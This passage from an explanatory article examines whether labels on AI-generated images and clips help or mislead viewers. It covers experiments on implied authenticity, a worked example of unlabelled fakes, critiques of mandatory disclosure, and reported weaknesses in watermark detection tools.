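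The experiment made this shortcut look worse than it may be in practice. Half of the AI images illustrated true claims, so a correct label did not indicate whether a claim was true. The researchers had to write new captions for the true posts because they could not find enough true stories with realistic AI images on fact-checking websites. Those websites mostly collect false stories, but respectable news organisations also rarely use realistic AI images. On a real news feed, an AI label may therefore be a reasonable warning sign.

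The greater trust in false claims shown with human-made images is harder to defend. For example, a real photograph of an old flood with a false date carries no AI label, so people who take a missing label as a sign of truth will be more likely to believe the date.

The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label on science posts made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. If that finding holds up, such labels could do more harm than good. But the finding conflicts with the larger studies of images, in which labels made people believe false claims less.

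In China, a research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the labelling rules took effect. Xinhua presents this as a success, and it might be, but users may also have become more suspicious of real content. The number of people using generative AI was growing quickly too, so some of the increase might have happened without labels.

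### Do people trust unlabelled fakes more?

The danger of implied authenticity depends on which fakes go unlabelled. Suppose a feed of 1,000 clips contains 800 real clips, 150 harmless synthetic ones and 50 malicious synthetic ones. Labels appear on 135 of the harmless synthetic clips but on none of the malicious ones, because the makers of malicious clips avoid labels.

| | All clips, before labelling | Unlabelled clips, after labelling |
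|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 865 |
| Real | 800 | 800 |
| Synthetic but harmless | 150 | 15 |
| Synthetic and malicious | 50 | 50 |
| Share that is synthetic | 20% | 7.5% |
| Share that is malicious | 5% | 5.8% |
| Malicious share of the synthetic clips | 25% | 77% |

An unlabelled clip is now more likely to be real, since the share of fakes has fallen from 20% to 7.5%. But viewers who feel safer from deception are mistaken, because the same 50 malicious clips are now in a smaller group and their share has risen slightly, from 5% to 5.8%. Most of the fakes left in that group are harmful.

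But if only eight of the 50 malicious clips were labelled, the malicious share of unlabelled clips would fall just below the original 5%. *Drowning in AI Slop* found labels on roughly a third of deepfakes on risky subjects. If a third of the malicious clips were labelled, the share would fall to 3.9%. The real rate for malicious clips may be lower, because some of those deepfakes were probably harmless and people who mean harm have more reason to remove the marks.

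#### What the experiments found

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether labels make viewers trust unlabelled images more. Participants saw 12 posts, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, while a third group saw no labels. The groups that saw labels rated unlabelled images as more authentic than the third group did, but only by 0.057 standard deviations. This effect was about a fifth the size of the drop in trust that labels caused for the labelled images.

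The experiment gives no sign that participants trusted unlabelled posts far too much. Half of all the posts were real, but six of the nine without labels were real. A viewer who knew those numbers should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled post was real from 50% to 67%. Participants did not know the numbers, and their ratings are not exact probabilities, but the ratings rose by only about two points on a 100-point scale. The increase was clearest for real photographs. For unlabelled AI images alone, it was too small to distinguish from chance, although the experiment may have had too few participants to detect an effect.

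Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter across the huge number of unlabelled posts on social media. The experiment took only about ten minutes, and people who have relied on labels for years may trust unlabelled content more than people who have just encountered them. Explaining the system may not solve the problem. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites research on credibility warnings in which unlabelled items gained credibility even after participants had learned how the labelling worked.

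### Is mandatory disclosure a weak tool in general?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, made a broader case against compulsory disclosure in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They examined mortgage forms, medical consent and online terms, among other examples, and concluded that such rules usually fail. For disclosure to work, legislators have to choose the right information, companies have to provide it, and people have to read it, understand it and use it well. They also argued that people receive far too many disclosures to pay attention to them all. In their view, legislators like disclosure because it looks helpful and costs little, and it can replace rules that would work better.

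Some of this criticism fits AI labels well. A two-word label is much easier to read than a mortgage contract, but people who see hundreds of labels may stop noticing them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also warn platforms and legislators not to use labels as an excuse to drop other safeguards against misinformation.

The experiments suggest that labels can also fail because people misunderstand them. Participants paid attention to the labels, but many used them to judge whether a story was true, which the labels did not show. Clearer explanations might reduce this mistake, as they did when Altay and Gilardi explained how little AI had contributed to an article. But a longer explanation would also be easier to ignore, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection would still apply.

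Defenders of labelling can reply that machine-readable marks do not depend on the public's attention. Software can check every upload, and a journalist can check a suspicious picture on behalf of thousands of readers. The Xi'an researchers also reported that hidden marks had helped investigators trace AI-made fake news across borders in 12 hours, compared with an average of 72 before. The tracing did not require any viewer to notice a label, though this was a single case reported by state media.

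The reply holds only if detection tools can read the marks reliably. In the September upload test, platforms missed many files whose marks were intact. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for the public detection tools that the EU and California had just begun to require from AI companies. Indicator reported that they found tools for six of the 13 companies they checked and fooled all but one of the tools. These failures should still be easier to correct than public inattention, because a regulator can test a company's detector and fine the company if it doesn't work, but cannot make people read a label.
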